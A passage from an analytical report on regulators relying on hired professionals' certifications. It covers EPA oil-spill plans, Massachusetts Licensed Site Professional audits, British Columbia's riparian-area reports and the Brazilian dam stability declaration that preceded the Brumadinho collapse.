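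EPA's main reason was cost. It believed that some small owners were breaking the rule because they worried about paying an engineer, and that a cheaper option would bring more of them into compliance. It also argued that small sites are simple, typically with a few off-the-shelf tanks and some short pipes in a layout that varies little between sites. In a 1995 survey of storage sites, those with more capacity tended to have more and larger spills and higher clean-up costs.

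Some commenters replied that a site storing little oil isn't necessarily safe. Others thought the limit was too low, because a site with two 5,000-gallon tanks and a few small containers would slightly exceed it. Several objected to the test of past spills, since hurricanes can cause spills that no owner could prevent, and a site with a clean record can still have a spill later. EPA stopped counting spills caused by natural disasters. It accepted that past spills don't necessarily predict future ones, but kept the test because it considered a clean record a reasonable sign that an owner could manage without an engineer.

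The survey doesn't quite support EPA's conclusion. It indicates that small sites spill less, but not that an engineer's review adds little to their safety. In 1995 all of these sites were supposed to have an engineer's certificate, so the engineers' reviews could have caused some of the difference.

EPA still requires an engineer to certify the parts of a plan that involve the most difficult judgements, where an owner wants to use an equivalent measure or claims that containment is impracticable. The agency also rejected a proposal, based on an analysis for the federal Small Business Administration, to exempt sites with 5,000 gallons or less from needing a written plan. It argued that writing down how a site complies can reveal flaws.

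EPA later added a simpler option for qualifying sites with no single tank above 5,000 gallons, whose owners can fill in a template. The owners certify that they know the rule, have visited the site, followed sound industry practice and set up inspections. They also promise to carry out the plan and confirm that management has committed the resources. The federal wording for these owners doesn't include the engineer's statement that the plan is adequate for the facility. They also don't risk losing an engineering licence if what they certify is wrong.

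During the same rulemaking, EPA considered requiring some self-certifying owners to send it a one-time notice that they existed. Commenters generally opposed this as a burden, and the agency dropped the idea because it didn't believe notification would further protect the environment.

### What the federal reviews found

Sixteen months later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Aboveground Oil Storage Tanks* (2008) that EPA didn't know where most of the regulated sites were. EPA estimated that there were about 571,000. Owners didn't have to report their sites, so EPA staff looked for them in spill records, state referrals, internet searches and the Yellow Pages. In fiscal years 2004 to 2006 they inspected 3,359 sites, about 0.6 per cent of the estimated total, a pace at which visiting every site once would take roughly 500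 years.

GAO had recommended an inventory of these sites in 1989. It also looked at six states with their own tank programmes, and five of them used registration and reporting systems. Those five states could inspect every site or pick the ones that seemed most likely to spill. EPA also tried to inspect the riskiest sites first, but it could choose only among the sites it had found.

By 2012 little had improved. EPA now estimated there were 640,000 sites, and it had inspected about 3,700 in fiscal years 2007 to 2010, fewer per year than GAO had counted. The EPA Office of Inspector General, its internal watchdog, found the agency "largely unaware of the identity and compliance status" of the vast majority of sites. EPA couldn't identify trends in compliance from its data systems, so it couldn't tell whether its efforts to improve the plans were working. The office recommended that EPA assess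 the quality of plans every two years.

After that report, EPA examined inspection records from fiscal years 2018 and 2019. Its *Quality and Consistency Review of SPCC and FRP Plans* covers 120 sites, chosen because inspectors had already found deficiencies there. Ten had no plan. The other 110 averaged four deficiencies each, most often in the plan's general content, containment, drainage or tank testing. Some diagrams left out key information, and some plans didn't show that the containment was the right size. EPA warned that the sample doesn't indicate how common such faults are across the programme.

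An engineer probably signed many of these plans, because EPA favoured larger sites, which can't certify their own. Some of the faults were the owner's, such as failing to review the plan every five years or to amend it when required. A missing containment calculation is harder for the engineer to excuse, because she attested that the plan met the rule's requirements, unless the site had changed since she signed. These results also come from compliance audits, not adequacy reviews.

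This evidence doesn't show whether an engineer's certification improves a plan. GAO's inspection figures predate self-certification, and EPA's later review doesn't separate the plans that engineers certified from those that owners certified themselves. We know of no comparison between the two groups and no newer inspection figures, though either may exist.

The inspection rate also affects how much an engineer risks by signing carelessly. In the earlier calculation, a $10 million licence was a $2 million deterrent when the professional body re-examined one review in five. At the rate GAO found, a plan had about a 1 per cent chance of inspection in the five years between the owner's compulsory reviews. The same licence would then be a deterrent of only about $0.1 million, even if every inspector recognised careless work and reported it to the engineer's licensing body.

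That body is a state board, not EPA. EPA's *PE certification and applying PE's seal* leaves the form of the certification to the law of the state where the engineer works. No case has come to light of a board disciplining an engineer over one of these plans, but each state has its own board, so such a case would be easy to miss. It is also unclear whether prosecutors have ever charged an engineer over a false certification. The Maryland Department of Labor's *Disciplinary Actions* gives examples of offences that boards do punish. Several entries from 2019 concern engineers who hadn't met continuing-education requirements, and one from 2022 records a $1,000 fine for signing and sealing work with a lapsed licence. A board can establish offences like these largely from its own records, without judging the quality of the engineering.

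## Contaminated land signed off by licensed professionals in Massachusetts

When someone cleans up polluted land in Massachusetts, a state-licensed private consultant called a Licensed Site Professional (LSP) usually decides when the work is finished. The polluter or landowner hires and pays the LSP. The Massachusetts Department of Environmental Protection (MassDEP) receives every signed opinion, whereas EPA usually never sees the signed plan under the oil-spill rule. MassDEP staff also re-examine some of the sites afterwards.

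The state used to approve these clean-ups itself. Under a 1983 law, Chapter 21E, state officials supervised the process for every release of oil or hazardous material, however small. *Rent-a-Regulator* (Seifter, 2006), a legal study of the scheme, reports that the legislature authorised 519 posts for this work but had funded only 236 by 1990. Developers complained that the wait was holding up land deals, and environmentalists complained that clean-ups were few and slow. The legislature amended the law in 1992, and in 1993 new regulations, the Massachusetts Contingency Plan, gave most of the decisions to licensed site professionals (LSPs).

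The number of closed sites then rose sharply. The state had processed only about 100 sites between 1985 and September 1993, according to Worcester Business Journal's *Brownfields program has paid off for mass business*, although MassDEP's records show almost 6,000 reported releases in roughly the same years. MassDEP's *Notifications* counts 45,332 closures since then. Annual closures peaked at 2,145 in fiscal year 1997 and numbered 947 in fiscal year 2025.

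This comparison makes the new scheme look better than it is. Many of the later closures were of fresh spills, which are usually quicker to deal with than decades-old contamination, and the 1993 regulations created shorter routes to closure for simple sites. A closure since 1993 generally means an LSP has signed an opinion, so the count can't show whether the opinions were right.

### From the first report to the final opinion

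A polluter must report a sudden spill within two hours, conditions such as a leaking tank or polluted groundwater near a well within 72 hours, and old contamination generally within 120 days. Owners who find a small amount of polluted soil can remove it themselves within the 120 days without reporting it, a concession similar to the one EPA makes for small oil sites. Otherwise they must hire a licensed site professional (LSP).

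Emergency work needs MassDEP's approval. For other simple clean-ups, the LSP can file a plan and start at once. Larger sites go through up to five phases, and the LSP signs an opinion at the end of each:

1. An initial investigation, which places the site in Tier I (more serious) or Tier II.
2. A full investigation of the contamination and the risk it poses.
3. The choice of a remedy.
4. The clean-up itself.
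5. Any further operation, maintenance or monitoring.

The process usually takes five to seven years, but an LSP can end it at any point if there is enough data to show that the site poses "no significant risk". About 9 per cent of closures carry conditions, often a legal restriction on how people may use the land. Another 2 per cent are temporary solutions, in which the contamination is contained and monitored.

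According to Horrigan's (2025) presentation on clean-up costs, MassDEP directly manages only Tier I sites, and very few petroleum sites fall into that tier. Seifter reported that the department had recently stopped requiring its own approval of permits for the worst sites.

The Massachusetts Legislature defines a licensed site professional's (LSP's) opinion on a clean-up as a judgement on whether the completed work has complied with Chapter 21E and the Contingency Plan. Because the plan requires the absence of significant risk, the LSP is judging adequacy as well as compliance. Before signing, the LSP must have done, managed or supervised the work, or periodically checked on the people doing it. LSPs often design a clean-up, carry it out and then approve it.

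### The licensing board and the auditors

Massachusetts has about 500 LSPs, licensed by an eleven-member state board. The head of MassDEP or a deputy chairs the board, and the governor appoints the other ten members, at least five of whom are LSPs. Applicants must pass an exam. Those with a science degree also need eight years of professional experience, including at least five in relevant work. Those who have only finished high school need fourteen years, including at least seven in relevant work. The board can censure LSPs, suspend them or revoke their licences.

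MassDEP audits their work at three levels, described in its *Authority, Mandate, and Funding for Audits*. In a Level 1 audit, an official goes through the submitted documents with a checklist, which takes an hour or two, according to Seifter. A Level 2 audit adds a site visit, usually to see whether a treatment system is working or an owner is respecting a restriction on the land. A Level 3 audit is a comprehensive review of one site's files, sometimes with new samples, and takes 30 to 80 hours. MassDEP has carried out more than 61,000 audits since fiscal year 2000, but 86 per cent were Level 1.

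Officials choose some sites for audit at random and others because something looks wrong. Ziegler (2013), one of the department's audit chiefs, said in a presentation, *Demystifying the Audit Process*, that every opinion closing a site got a Level 1 audit within about six months. The department had two years to begin a random audit and five to begin a targeted one, with no time limit where the land carried a use restriction.

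The law originally required MassDEP to audit 20 per cent of fee-paying sites each year. In the fiscal year 2012 budget, the legislature replaced that figure with a "statistically significant number, as determined by the department", according to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Improve Department of Environmental Protection Efficiencies*.

If an opinion fails the audit, the owner must correct the violations by a deadline, which may mean more sampling or digging. An LSP then certifies that the owner has completed the corrections, under the Code of Massachusetts Regulations' *Post-audit Completion Statements*. In the worst cases, MassDEP invalidates the opinion and reopens the site. The grounds Ziegler gives for this include a remaining significant risk and an uncontrolled source of pollution. The auditors therefore review a sample of sites for adequacy after the signatory has finished.

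### What the auditors found

Most of the published failure rates come from Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), an advocacy group for environmental agency staff. It opposes the scheme but took its numbers from MassDEP. The table combines figures from PEER's *State Audits Find Three-Fourths of Toxic Clean-Ups Deficient* and *New Jersey Model for Privatized Toxic Clean-Ups Fails Audits* (2008) with a count from *Lessons from the FY 2011 NOAFs* (2014), by the LSPs' own association (LSPA).

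| Period | Audits | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal years 1994–2000 | Audited clean-ups | Under half needed more work; 5% withdrawn | PEER |
| Fiscal year 2005 | Full audits | 25% passed; 71% needed follow-up; 9% withdrawn | PEER |
| April–June 2007 | 30 at Level 3 | 21 (70%) had serious violations | PEER |
| April–June 2007 | 89 at Level 2 | 24 (27%) had violations | PEER |
| Fiscal year 2011 | 368 written findings, mostly from site inspections | 131 (36%) had violations | LSPA |

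Officials send many sites to Level 3 after spotting a problem in a shorter audit, so these aren't failure rates for all LSP opinions. Only about 20 to 35 per cent of Level 3 audits were random when Seifter asked the department, and the published results don't separate the random audits from the rest.

The same problem affects PEER's claim that serious failures almost doubled after 2000. MassDEP introduced the three levels that year, so its later full audits probably focused more on sites that already looked suspect. Some of the increase may be real, but these figures can't show how much.

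A failed audit doesn't necessarily mean the land was dangerous. Seifter found that MassDEP most often asked for follow-up because the LSP hadn't supplied enough evidence that the clean-up was complete. Another round of sampling might show that the site was safe, but the LSP had still signed too early.

MassDEP doesn't audit the clean-ups it runs itself, so nobody can say whether state officials would have made fewer mistakes than the licensed professionals. Its staff told Seifter they assumed they would achieve nearly full compliance, apart from missed deadlines.

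### Published limits and site-specific assessments

LSPs can use three methods to show that a site is safe enough. Under Method 1, they compare the concentration of each chemical with a limit in a published table. Method 2 adjusts those limits for local conditions. Under Method 3, someone estimates who will come into contact with the chemicals at that particular site, for how long, and how that affects their risk of cancer or other illness. That risk must not exceed the state's limit. Horrigan reported that, of about 2,100 petroleum-tank closures paid for by a state fund, 47 per cent used Method 1, 14 per cent Method 2 and 39 per cent Method 3.

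Method 3 is probably easier to get wrong than the other methods. An experienced LSP told Seifter that perhaps six to ten of the roughly 500 licensees had training in sophisticated risk assessment, so most would have to hire a specialist or work outside their expertise. But the published audit results don't separate opinions by method, so they can't show whether Method 3 opinions fail more often.

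The most common violation at Level 3 in spring 2007 was failing to establish the extent or concentration of the contamination. This can undermine an opinion under either method, because even a table of limits can only be applied to chemicals that were sampled. Ziegler also gave the example of a simple petroleum spill that appeared to meet the Method 1 limits only because someone had miscalculated the concentrations.

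A disciplinary case in the LSP Board's *Summary of Final Disciplinary Actions* (2026) shows how a site-specific assessment can go wrong. A dry cleaner had dumped solvent behind a building that later became a video store. In 2003 an LSP found very high levels of solvent vapour in the soil beside the building. A risk assessor told the LSP that the cancer risk exceeded the state's limit for no significant risk, but the LSP didn't ask by how much or test the air inside the building.

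MassDEP read the LSP's report in 2004 and ordered indoor tests. The assessor then estimated that a full-time employee who stayed for five years would face an extra lifetime cancer risk of 6 in 100,000. The report argued that a part-time employee who stayed for two years was a more realistic case, and that in any event the threshold for an imminent hazard was 1 in 10,000. MassDEP pointed out that the threshold was 1 in 100,000, and the occupants evacuated the building.

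Two specialists could reasonably disagree about how long people work in a video store, but not about the threshold, which the state had published. The engineer certifying an oil-spill plan has no equivalent figure, so an inspector who thought the plan inadequate would have a harder time proving it.

The best evidence on how licensed site professionals (LSPs) use discretion comes from how they classified sites, not how they closed them. Until 2014, LSPs filled in a scoresheet for each site, and a high enough score put the site in Tier I, which meant more state supervision. Most of the score depended on set criteria, but one component let the LSP add or subtract points on judgement alone. *Socioeconomic Disparities in Privatized Pollution Remediation* (Marion and West, 2024) found that scores bunched just below the Tier I cut-off. If the scores had followed a smooth distribution, the number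 of Tier I sites would have been over 20 per cent higher.

LSPs rarely used the judgement component except at sites that would otherwise have been placed in a more serious tier. Setting it to zero would have increased the number of Tier I sites by 13 per cent, which accounts for almost two-thirds of the bunching. The rest must have come from parts of the scoresheet that were meant to allow less discretion.

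Sites just below the cut-off were also less likely to reach a permanent solution with no significant risk, and more likely to close with restrictions on the land. The bunching was worse in poorer neighbourhoods and in those with a larger share of residents of colour. When the state dropped the scoring system in 2014, the share of sites in the most lenient tier fell substantially.

### What an LSP stands to lose

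The LSP in the video-store case accepted an eight-month suspension in August 2014, without admitting a violation, more than ten years after signing the report. Other cases have also taken years. A 2008 complaint ended in October 2024, when the LSP surrendered the licence and agreed not to reapply for a year. In July 2018, MassDEP filed a complaint alleging that an LSP had failed to report an imminent hazard in a home. That case ended in January 2026 with a 90-day suspension.

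The board's list contains 56 public outcomes up to February 2026, or fewer than two a year. They comprise 19 suspensions, 13 public censures, 9 surrendered licences, 7 revocations, 6 bans on reapplying and 2 withdrawn licences. All seven revocations came from complaints filed between 1996 and 2001. The list leaves out private censures, so the board has disciplined more people than the list shows.

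MassDEP's audits seldom lead it to refer an LSP to the board. According to a presentation by MassDEP (2012), the department took 21 higher-level enforcement actions in fiscal year 2012 and referred one or two LSPs. Owners closed 1,333 sites that year. When an LSP's opinion is found inadequate, the owner, rather than the LSP, must answer to MassDEP and arrange any further work. The owner may be able to sue the LSP or hire someone else next time, but an LSP who signs too early has little reason to expect a suspension.

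### The critics and the state

Critics' first objection is that the client chooses the licensed site professional (LSP) who signs. Marion and West found LSPs advertising that they had reduced clients' costs by getting sites into Tier II. They also cite Seifter's finding that owners often pay one LSP a fixed price both to score a site and to clean it up, so the LSP keeps any money saved by a lighter clean-up.

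The other main complaint is that a privatised scheme still needs public staff. The state estimated it would need 324 people to run this one, but it had 165 in September 2005. PEER argued in 2008 that the audit failures showed private sign-off couldn't replace strict public oversight. The later change to the audit target removed the minimum that might have protected the audits from budget cuts.

MassDEP explains the 1992 change by saying it couldn't oversee thousands of clean-ups at a reasonable pace. Under the legislature's new wording, the department must also direct its audits where they will be most efficient and effective, and thirty hours spent on a suspicious site may well do more good than the same time spent on one chosen at random. But to learn how often LSPs are wrong, the state also needs to audit a random sample and publish those results separately.

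In 2009 New Jersey adopted a scheme modelled largely on the one in Massachusetts. PEER had warned the year before that New Jersey's environmental department had a hiring freeze and more than 16,000 contaminated sites that it hadn't ranked by risk, so it faced much the same shortage of staff. No comparable audit results from New Jersey have come to light, so it is unclear whether LSPs' counterparts there fail as often. There is better evidence that the bunching also occurs outside Massachusetts, since pollution auditors in Gujarat reported figures just inside the limit when the plants chose and paid them.

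## Streamside building certified by hired professionals in British Columbia

Massachusetts officials can reopen a polluted site after a professional has signed it off. In British Columbia, officials held up building projects near streams and lakes until they were satisfied with a hired professional's report on the project. In 2011 a court ruled that the law didn't let them do this.

British Columbia's Riparian Areas Regulation took effect on 31 March 2005. Riparian areas are the strips of land beside water, where trees shade the stream, hold the bank together and drop leaves, wood and insects that help support salmon and other fish. The regulation covered 15 regional districts with about 74 per cent of the province's people, according to *Striking a Balance* (2014), an investigation by the BC Ombudsperson, who handles complaints about public bodies.

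A 2001 regulation had directed local governments to set no-build strips according to the type of stream and the vegetation beside it. Critics objected that it banned building on some land without considering whether a careful design could protect the fish. A developers' group lobbied for its repeal, and the environment ministry said it was inflexible and took up significant government resources. The 2005 regulation left the decision about each site to a professional hired by the landowner.

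### What the professional certified

Anyone who wanted to build homes, shops or factories within about 30 metres of a stream's high-water mark first had to hire a "qualified environmental professional". The professional could be a biologist, agrologist, forester, geoscientist, engineer or technologist registered with a professional association.

The professional used either a simple or a detailed method to work out how wide a strip beside the water needed protection. The simple method had default widths that depended on the vegetation and on whether the stream was permanent. In the detailed method, the professional also considered the stream's width and channel shape, estimated how far from the water each feature that fish depend on extended, and used the largest distance. The detailed method could produce a narrower strip.

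Under section 4 of British Columbia's *Riparian Areas Regulation*, the professional then certified that they were qualified and had followed the prescribed method. They also gave an opinion that the development would cause no "harmful alteration, disruption or destruction" of the natural features that support fish. The opinion could depend on the landowner protecting the strip and taking other measures, such as putting up a fence or replanting the bank. If the professional expected harm that these measures couldn't prevent, the landowner needed permission from the federal department, Fisheries and Oceans Canada.

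In the report, the professional therefore certified that the method had been followed and judged that the project was safe enough for fish. The method gave detailed instructions for calculating the strip. But West Coast Environmental Law's critique *BC law fails to protect fish habitat* pointed out that neither the method nor the regulation told the professional how to decide whether a development would cause harm.

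The professional uploaded the report to a government website and answered a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they were qualified. After the last "yes", the website immediately emailed the ministry, the federal department and the local government. The local government could then approve the project, even if no official had read the report.

The opinion also protected the landowner. The federal department considered that an owner with a no-harm opinion had shown due diligence, even if the building later damaged fish habitat. The professional's association could still discipline them, but only if somebody noticed the mistake and complained.

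### Yanke v Salmon Arm

Gregory Yanke owned a lot beside Shuswap Lake in Salmon Arm. According to the Salmon Arm Observer's *City court case breaks legal ground*, the dispute began in 2007, when the owners wanted to build a house 15 metres from the lake because the lot had little room elsewhere.

According to the law firm Bull Housser Tupper's *The Riparian Dissonance* (2011), the biologist whom Yanke hired calculated that the protected strip should be 26 metres wide. But the biologist's opinion, in the same report, was that a house 15 metres from the stream, 11 metres inside the strip, wouldn't harm fish habitat.

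The city approved the house on condition that the ministry and the federal department approved it too. According to Blakes (2010), a law firm's summary of the first ruling, the federal department agreed that the house wouldn't harm fish habitat but thought a different design could reduce its effect on the shore. The city then withheld its approval. The ministry also refused to notify the city that it had received an acceptable report, and Yanke went to court.

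The officials were following the ministry's 2006 guidebook and its 2008 agreement with the federal department and the union of municipalities. These documents treated the strip as closed to building unless a public body allowed an exception. A local government could change the boundary slightly, which was known as "flexing", and the federal department dealt with other requests. This procedure gave the calculated strip a practical purpose, but it was not in the regulation.

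In June 2010 the Supreme Court of British Columbia, a trial court, ruled for Yanke, mainly because of a covenant on his lot. The covenant, meant to reduce flood damage, already kept buildings 15 metres from the lake. The judge decided that it had set the protected strip under the 2001 rules, so the newer regulation didn't apply. He added that even if the regulation did apply, a project that wouldn't harm fish habitat didn't need approval from the ministry or the federal department, and that the guidebook had no legal force.

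The province appealed, although Yanke had already built the house. In July 2011 the Court of Appeal rejected the argument about the covenant but agreed that the project didn't need the two approvals. It held that the officials' "elaborate regulatory framework" had "no basis in law". The regulation allowed building inside the strip if a professional certified that it would do no harm, and no public body had the power to move the strip's boundary.

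The court set aside the declarations Yanke had won in the lower court. According to Blakes (2011), it still awarded him his legal costs because the province had wanted the court to interpret the regulation to match what officials were already doing.

### Who could still reject a report

After the ruling, the federal department couldn't veto a project if the professional had given an opinion that it would do no harm, but it could still refuse permission for a project that would damage fish habitat.

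The ministry couldn't withhold or delay its notice to the local government while it waited for the federal department to approve a report. Young Anderson's *Court of Appeal Scuttles Riparian Area "Variance" Procedure* (2011), a bulletin from lawyers who advise municipalities, concluded that local governments were entitled to the notice if the report complied with the regulation and the prescribed method, and that a court could order the ministry to send the notice.

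That condition may have left the ministry some power. The regulation defined an assessment report as one that followed the method, so officials could argue that a report that ignored it didn't count. The BC Ombudsperson was less confident. She found that the ruling raised "serious questions" about what the ministry could do with a non-compliant report, and recommended changing the regulation so that officials could finish their review before notifying the local government. In any case, the website sent the notice before officials could look for mistakes.

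Local governments still made the final decision on whether to approve building, but they didn't have to question the professional's certificate. Some told the Ombudsperson that they lacked the expertise to judge even small changes to a streamside strip. A council was therefore poorly placed to overrule a hired biologist, and the regulation didn't clearly give the ministry's own biologists the power to do so.

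### What the Ombudsperson found in 2014

Ministry staff reviewed every report until July 2009, when the ministry reduced the target to 20 per cent of the reports in each region. The ministry couldn't give the Ombudsperson a clear reason for that figure, and it didn't ensure that every region met it. Staff on the west coast still reviewed most of the reports they received, but staff in most other regions reviewed few.

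The ministry received 732 reports in 2008 and 2009 combined. At that rate, a target of reviewing 20 per cent meant about 73 reviews a year. Five regional employees worked on the scheme, so each would have needed to review about fifteen reports a year, on top of site visits and any other duties.

The reviews that staff did carry out found enough non-compliance to need follow-up. But the ministry had no province-wide process for handling a bad report or complaining to the professional's association. It also kept no central record of what happened after staff referred a problem to another agency. A professional whose report failed a check might face no consequences, whereas inaccurate readings in the Gujarat trial eventually cost auditors money.

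The ministry also aimed to visit enough sites to be 90 per cent confident that no more than 10 per cent broke the rules. Visits to 22 randomly chosen sites would be enough if staff found no violations, because if one site in ten broke the rules, all 22 would pass less than 10 per cent of the time. If staff found one violation, they would need 38 visits in total. The ministry made fewer visits than its own plan required. Staff also removed a site from the list if building hadn't started when they planned to visit, and never put it back, so an owner who built later could escape a visit.

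The Ombudsperson also found problems with who was signing the reports. About 40,000 people belonged to the relevant associations, and by July 2013, 213 people had submitted reports. Two of them, who had submitted ten reports between them, called themselves registered biologists but weren't on the membership list that their association gave the Ombudsperson. A third person submitted a report more than a year after leaving the same association. Another three people, who had submitted nine reports between them, gave professional titles that the regulation's method didn't recognise.

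The website asked for a registration number but didn't check it. A professional association can't take away a licence that the signatory doesn't have, so the main deterrent to signing improperly may have been missing in these cases.

The training course was voluntary, and even people who failed it could submit reports. The reports never expired. One professional submitted a report in 2008 for a project due to start in 2014, before the owner had any specific building plans. The professional wrote that the site would later need a plan for handling rainwater, but the owner had already met the regulation's requirement to submit a report.

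The ministry accepted 24 of the Ombudsperson's 25 recommendations. It rejected the recommendation to review every report, arguing that this was unnecessary when the government relied on professionals, but it agreed to review every report for at least two years.

### The case for relying on professionals

The ministry's position has some merit. A professional who has studied a particular shoreline may know more about it than an official who has only read the report. A fixed strip can also stop a landowner from building where it would do no harm. In Yanke's case, even the federal department agreed with the biologist about the effect on fish habitat.

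Developers' lawyers made a related argument about legal certainty. In 2004, the law firm Blakes warned that the new regulation would draw the federal department into projects outside its authority, and after the first ruling the firm said this had happened. On this view, an owner with a no-harm opinion shouldn't have to satisfy a second agency that has no power over harmless projects.

Two professional associations told the Ombudsperson that their members lacked guidelines for streamside assessments. In other fields, such as landslide assessments and forest roads, the associations had helped write guidelines that set a standard of conduct and could be used in disciplinary cases. The ministry had started to develop similar guidelines for streamside assessments but stopped in 2008 for lack of money. The associations supported professional judgement and wanted to resume work on the guidelines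 if the ministry took the lead and provided expertise and funding.

West Coast Environmental Law objected that the developer was paying the person who made the key decision about a public resource. It also saw no obvious legal way to challenge that person's opinion. Clearer guidelines would help with the second problem by giving a disciplinary panel something to compare the work with, but the developer would still be paying the professional.

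Haddock's 2018 review recommended a single law for the professional associations and an independent office to oversee them. These changes would strengthen the supervision of people who sign reports, but the ministry would still need its own power to reject a bad report.

### The 2019 regulation

The ministry didn't get that power until eight years after the Yanke ruling. It had told the Ombudsperson that it was waiting for changes to federal fisheries law, which took effect in November 2013. She didn't accept this as a reason for delay, because the province could amend its own regulation.

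The Government of British Columbia's *Riparian Areas Protection Regulation* (2019) took effect on 1 November 2019. Professionals now submit their reports to the minister, who may send a copy to the local government or reject the report. A local government can't approve a project under the regulation without receiving a report from the minister.

The minister may reject a report if it is incomplete or improperly prepared, or if the professional didn't carry out the assessment as the regulation and its technical manuals require. These grounds mostly concern whether the professional followed the rules. For example, an official can reject a report if the professional measured from the wrong point on the bank. Disagreeing with the professional's opinion isn't a separate ground for rejection. An official who doubted that a drainage plan would protect the fish would probably have to argue that the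 report didn't recommend measures to avoid the hazard, which the regulation requires.

The regulation also states that the minister doesn't have to review a report before passing it on, although officials may refuse a deficient one.

The new rules rely less on the professional's opinion. They generally ban building in the protected strip, even if a professional thinks it would do no harm. Yanke's house, 11 metres inside the strip, would now be banned unless the lot qualified for an "undue hardship" exception.

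Under that exception, a lot of 1,000 square metres has an allowable footprint of 30 per cent, or 300 square metres, if people have already built on or altered no more than 70 per cent of it. If the strip and other restrictions leave only 200 square metres for building, the lot can qualify, provided the owner has first tried to get the other restrictions relaxed. The owner may then build on parts of the strip that people have already disturbed, as long as the disturbed area of the whole lot doesn't exceed 300 square metres after the work. An official can check most of this using a site plan and simple arithmetic.

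The lead professional still has to give an opinion on whether the project meets the standard, and must sign statements that the assessment followed the rules and the report is complete. The developer must also sign a statement that they have read the report. Reports now expire five years after the local government receives them.

Lead professionals must also pass a three-day course. Three professional associations have jointly published *Guidelines for Legislated Riparian Area Assessments*, which ministry staff helped review, so a disciplinary panel has more written guidance to draw on than it did in 2014.

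The Professional Governance Act, which followed Haddock's review, brought the associations under one law and created a superintendent to oversee how they regulate their members. Everyone who signs a streamside report must be registered under the Act and in good standing. The ministry remains responsible for the streamside reports.

### The Ombudsperson's 2022 update

By January 2022 the ministry had implemented 18 of the 25 recommendations, up from four in June 2015, according to the BC Ombudsperson's *Final Report on the Implementation of Recommendations from Striking a Balance* (2022). The count includes changes that achieved a recommendation's aim in a different way. The ministry had originally rejected one of the 18, the recommendation to review every report. Because the 2019 regulation doesn't require these reviews, a future minister could return to checking a sample without changing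 the law.

The update also cites a 2015 ministry study, which found that 46 per cent of local governments fully complied with the regulation, 35 per cent mostly complied and 17 per cent didn't comply. These figures measure bylaws and procedures, not the accuracy of professionals' reports. The share of reports that officials reject under the new rules would be a better measure of the professionals' work. The ministry still can't force a local government to comply.

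Local governments may also have limited power to be stricter than the professional. The Cowichan Valley Regional District had a policy of refusing permits for building inside a protected strip, even if the professional had given a no-harm opinion. In a 2023 case about that policy, the Court of Appeal cast doubt on whether the type of permit local governments use for this purpose is adequate, according to Young Anderson's *Court of Appeal Scales Back Riparian Area Protection Powers*.

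In 2014 the ministry had no process for finding out whether the streamside strips were wide enough to protect fish. In 2022 the Ombudsperson wrote that recent floods and droughts had made the ministry's work on this more urgent. Until that work is done, an official can establish that a professional followed the manual, but not whether doing so is enough to protect fish.

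## Dam stability declarations in Brazil and the Brumadinho collapse

In Brazil, engineers certify the stability of dams that stand above mines and villages. On 25 January 2019, one of these dams collapsed near the town of Brumadinho and killed 270 people. The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, had declared it stable four months earlier.

The dam, known as Dam I, belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest producers of iron ore. It held tailings, the wet waste left after a mine extracts the ore from crushed rock. The death toll of 272 given in some accounts includes two unborn children.

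### What the engineer declared

A 2010 federal law made mine owners responsible for the safety of their dams. Under a 2017 ordinance, owners had to send the federal mining regulator, now called the National Mining Agency (ANM), a stability declaration every March and September. The owner's own engineers could prepare the March declaration, but the owner had to hire an outside firm for the September one. The engineer in charge and a representative of the owner signed it. Every few years the owner also had to commission a more thorough safety review, which ended in another declaration.

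In the declaration, the engineer reported having inspected the dam and attested that it was stable, but didn't state the safety margin. The owner kept the calculations on file in a longer report, which inspectors could ask to see.

The regulator mainly acted when an owner sent no declaration, or one that didn't attest stability. The dam then had to stop operating, and iG's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026) describes the same rule as still in force. A favourable declaration didn't normally prompt anyone to check the engineer's reasoning. According to press reports after the collapse, the agency had about 35 inspectors for some 790 mining dams, so it could hardly have checked them all twice a year.

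### Factor of safety and liquefaction

A dam's factor of safety is the strength resisting a slide divided by the load that could cause one. At a factor of 1, the slope is about to fail. Engineers ask for more than 1 because they can only estimate the strength of the material inside. A dam with a calculated factor of 1.3 would still stand if its true strength were 20 per cent below the estimate, whereas a shortfall of about 8 per cent would be enough for a dam with a factor of 1.09 to fail.

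The result depends heavily on whether water can drain from the tailings as they deform. When they deform slowly, water drains out and the grains stay in contact, carrying the load. But if loose, wet grains shift suddenly, they tend to pack more tightly, which raises the pressure of the water trapped between them. In this process, called liquefaction, the grains lose contact and the material can turn from a solid into a heavy liquid within seconds. To check for this risk, engineers calculate a second, "undrained" factor of safety, which assumes that the water can't escape in time.

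Brazil's technical standard for tailings dams set a minimum factor of safety of 1.5 for drained conditions. For undrained conditions, it left the minimum to the designer's judgement and good engineering practice. Engineers commonly used 1.3, but someone who accepted a lower figure wasn't clearly breaking a rule.

### How Dam I was certified

*Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure* (Robertson, de Melo and colleagues, 2019) describes a dam that was difficult to make safe. Its builders raised it ten times over 37 years using the upstream method, in which each new section rests partly on the tailings behind the previous one. The slope was steep and had little internal drainage. Vale stopped adding tailings in July 2016, but the water level near the foot of the dam stayed high. In early 2018 contractors installed 14 deep drains to lower it, but stopped after an incident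 during work on the fifteenth. Vale (2019) disclosed that its outside lawyers had hired the panel, which examined the technical causes but not who was to blame.

The main source on the conduct of the people who signed is the case brought by prosecutors in the state of Minas Gerais. No court has yet ruled on it. The prosecutors say that Potamos, a Brazilian consultancy, calculated an undrained factor of safety of about 1.06 in 2017. They also say that another consultancy, Tractebel, would not sign the September 2018 declaration, and that Vale turned to TÜV SÜD instead.

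TÜV SÜD's engineers calculated a safety factor of 1.09 for the dam, below the minimum of 1.3. In May 2018, before they had finished the study, one of them wrote to colleagues that the dam would probably miss this minimum. He wrote that, strictly speaking, they wouldn't be able to sign the stability declaration, and that he expected Vale to press them on whether they would sign anyway. The people suing TÜV SÜD also cite other messages from that month. Estado de Minas' *Caso Brumadinho* (2026) reports that in these messages, employees worried about losing Vale's contracts if they refused. TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary declared the dam stable in June and again in September.

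According to iG, the prosecutors conclude from the emails that the Brazilian staff and a German manager knew the dam was unstable and gave in to Vale. The emails partly support this, since they show that at least one engineer treated 1.3 as the minimum and expected pressure from the client. But the engineers could have known that the dam missed the target without expecting it to collapse, and they may have persuaded themselves that 1.09 was enough.

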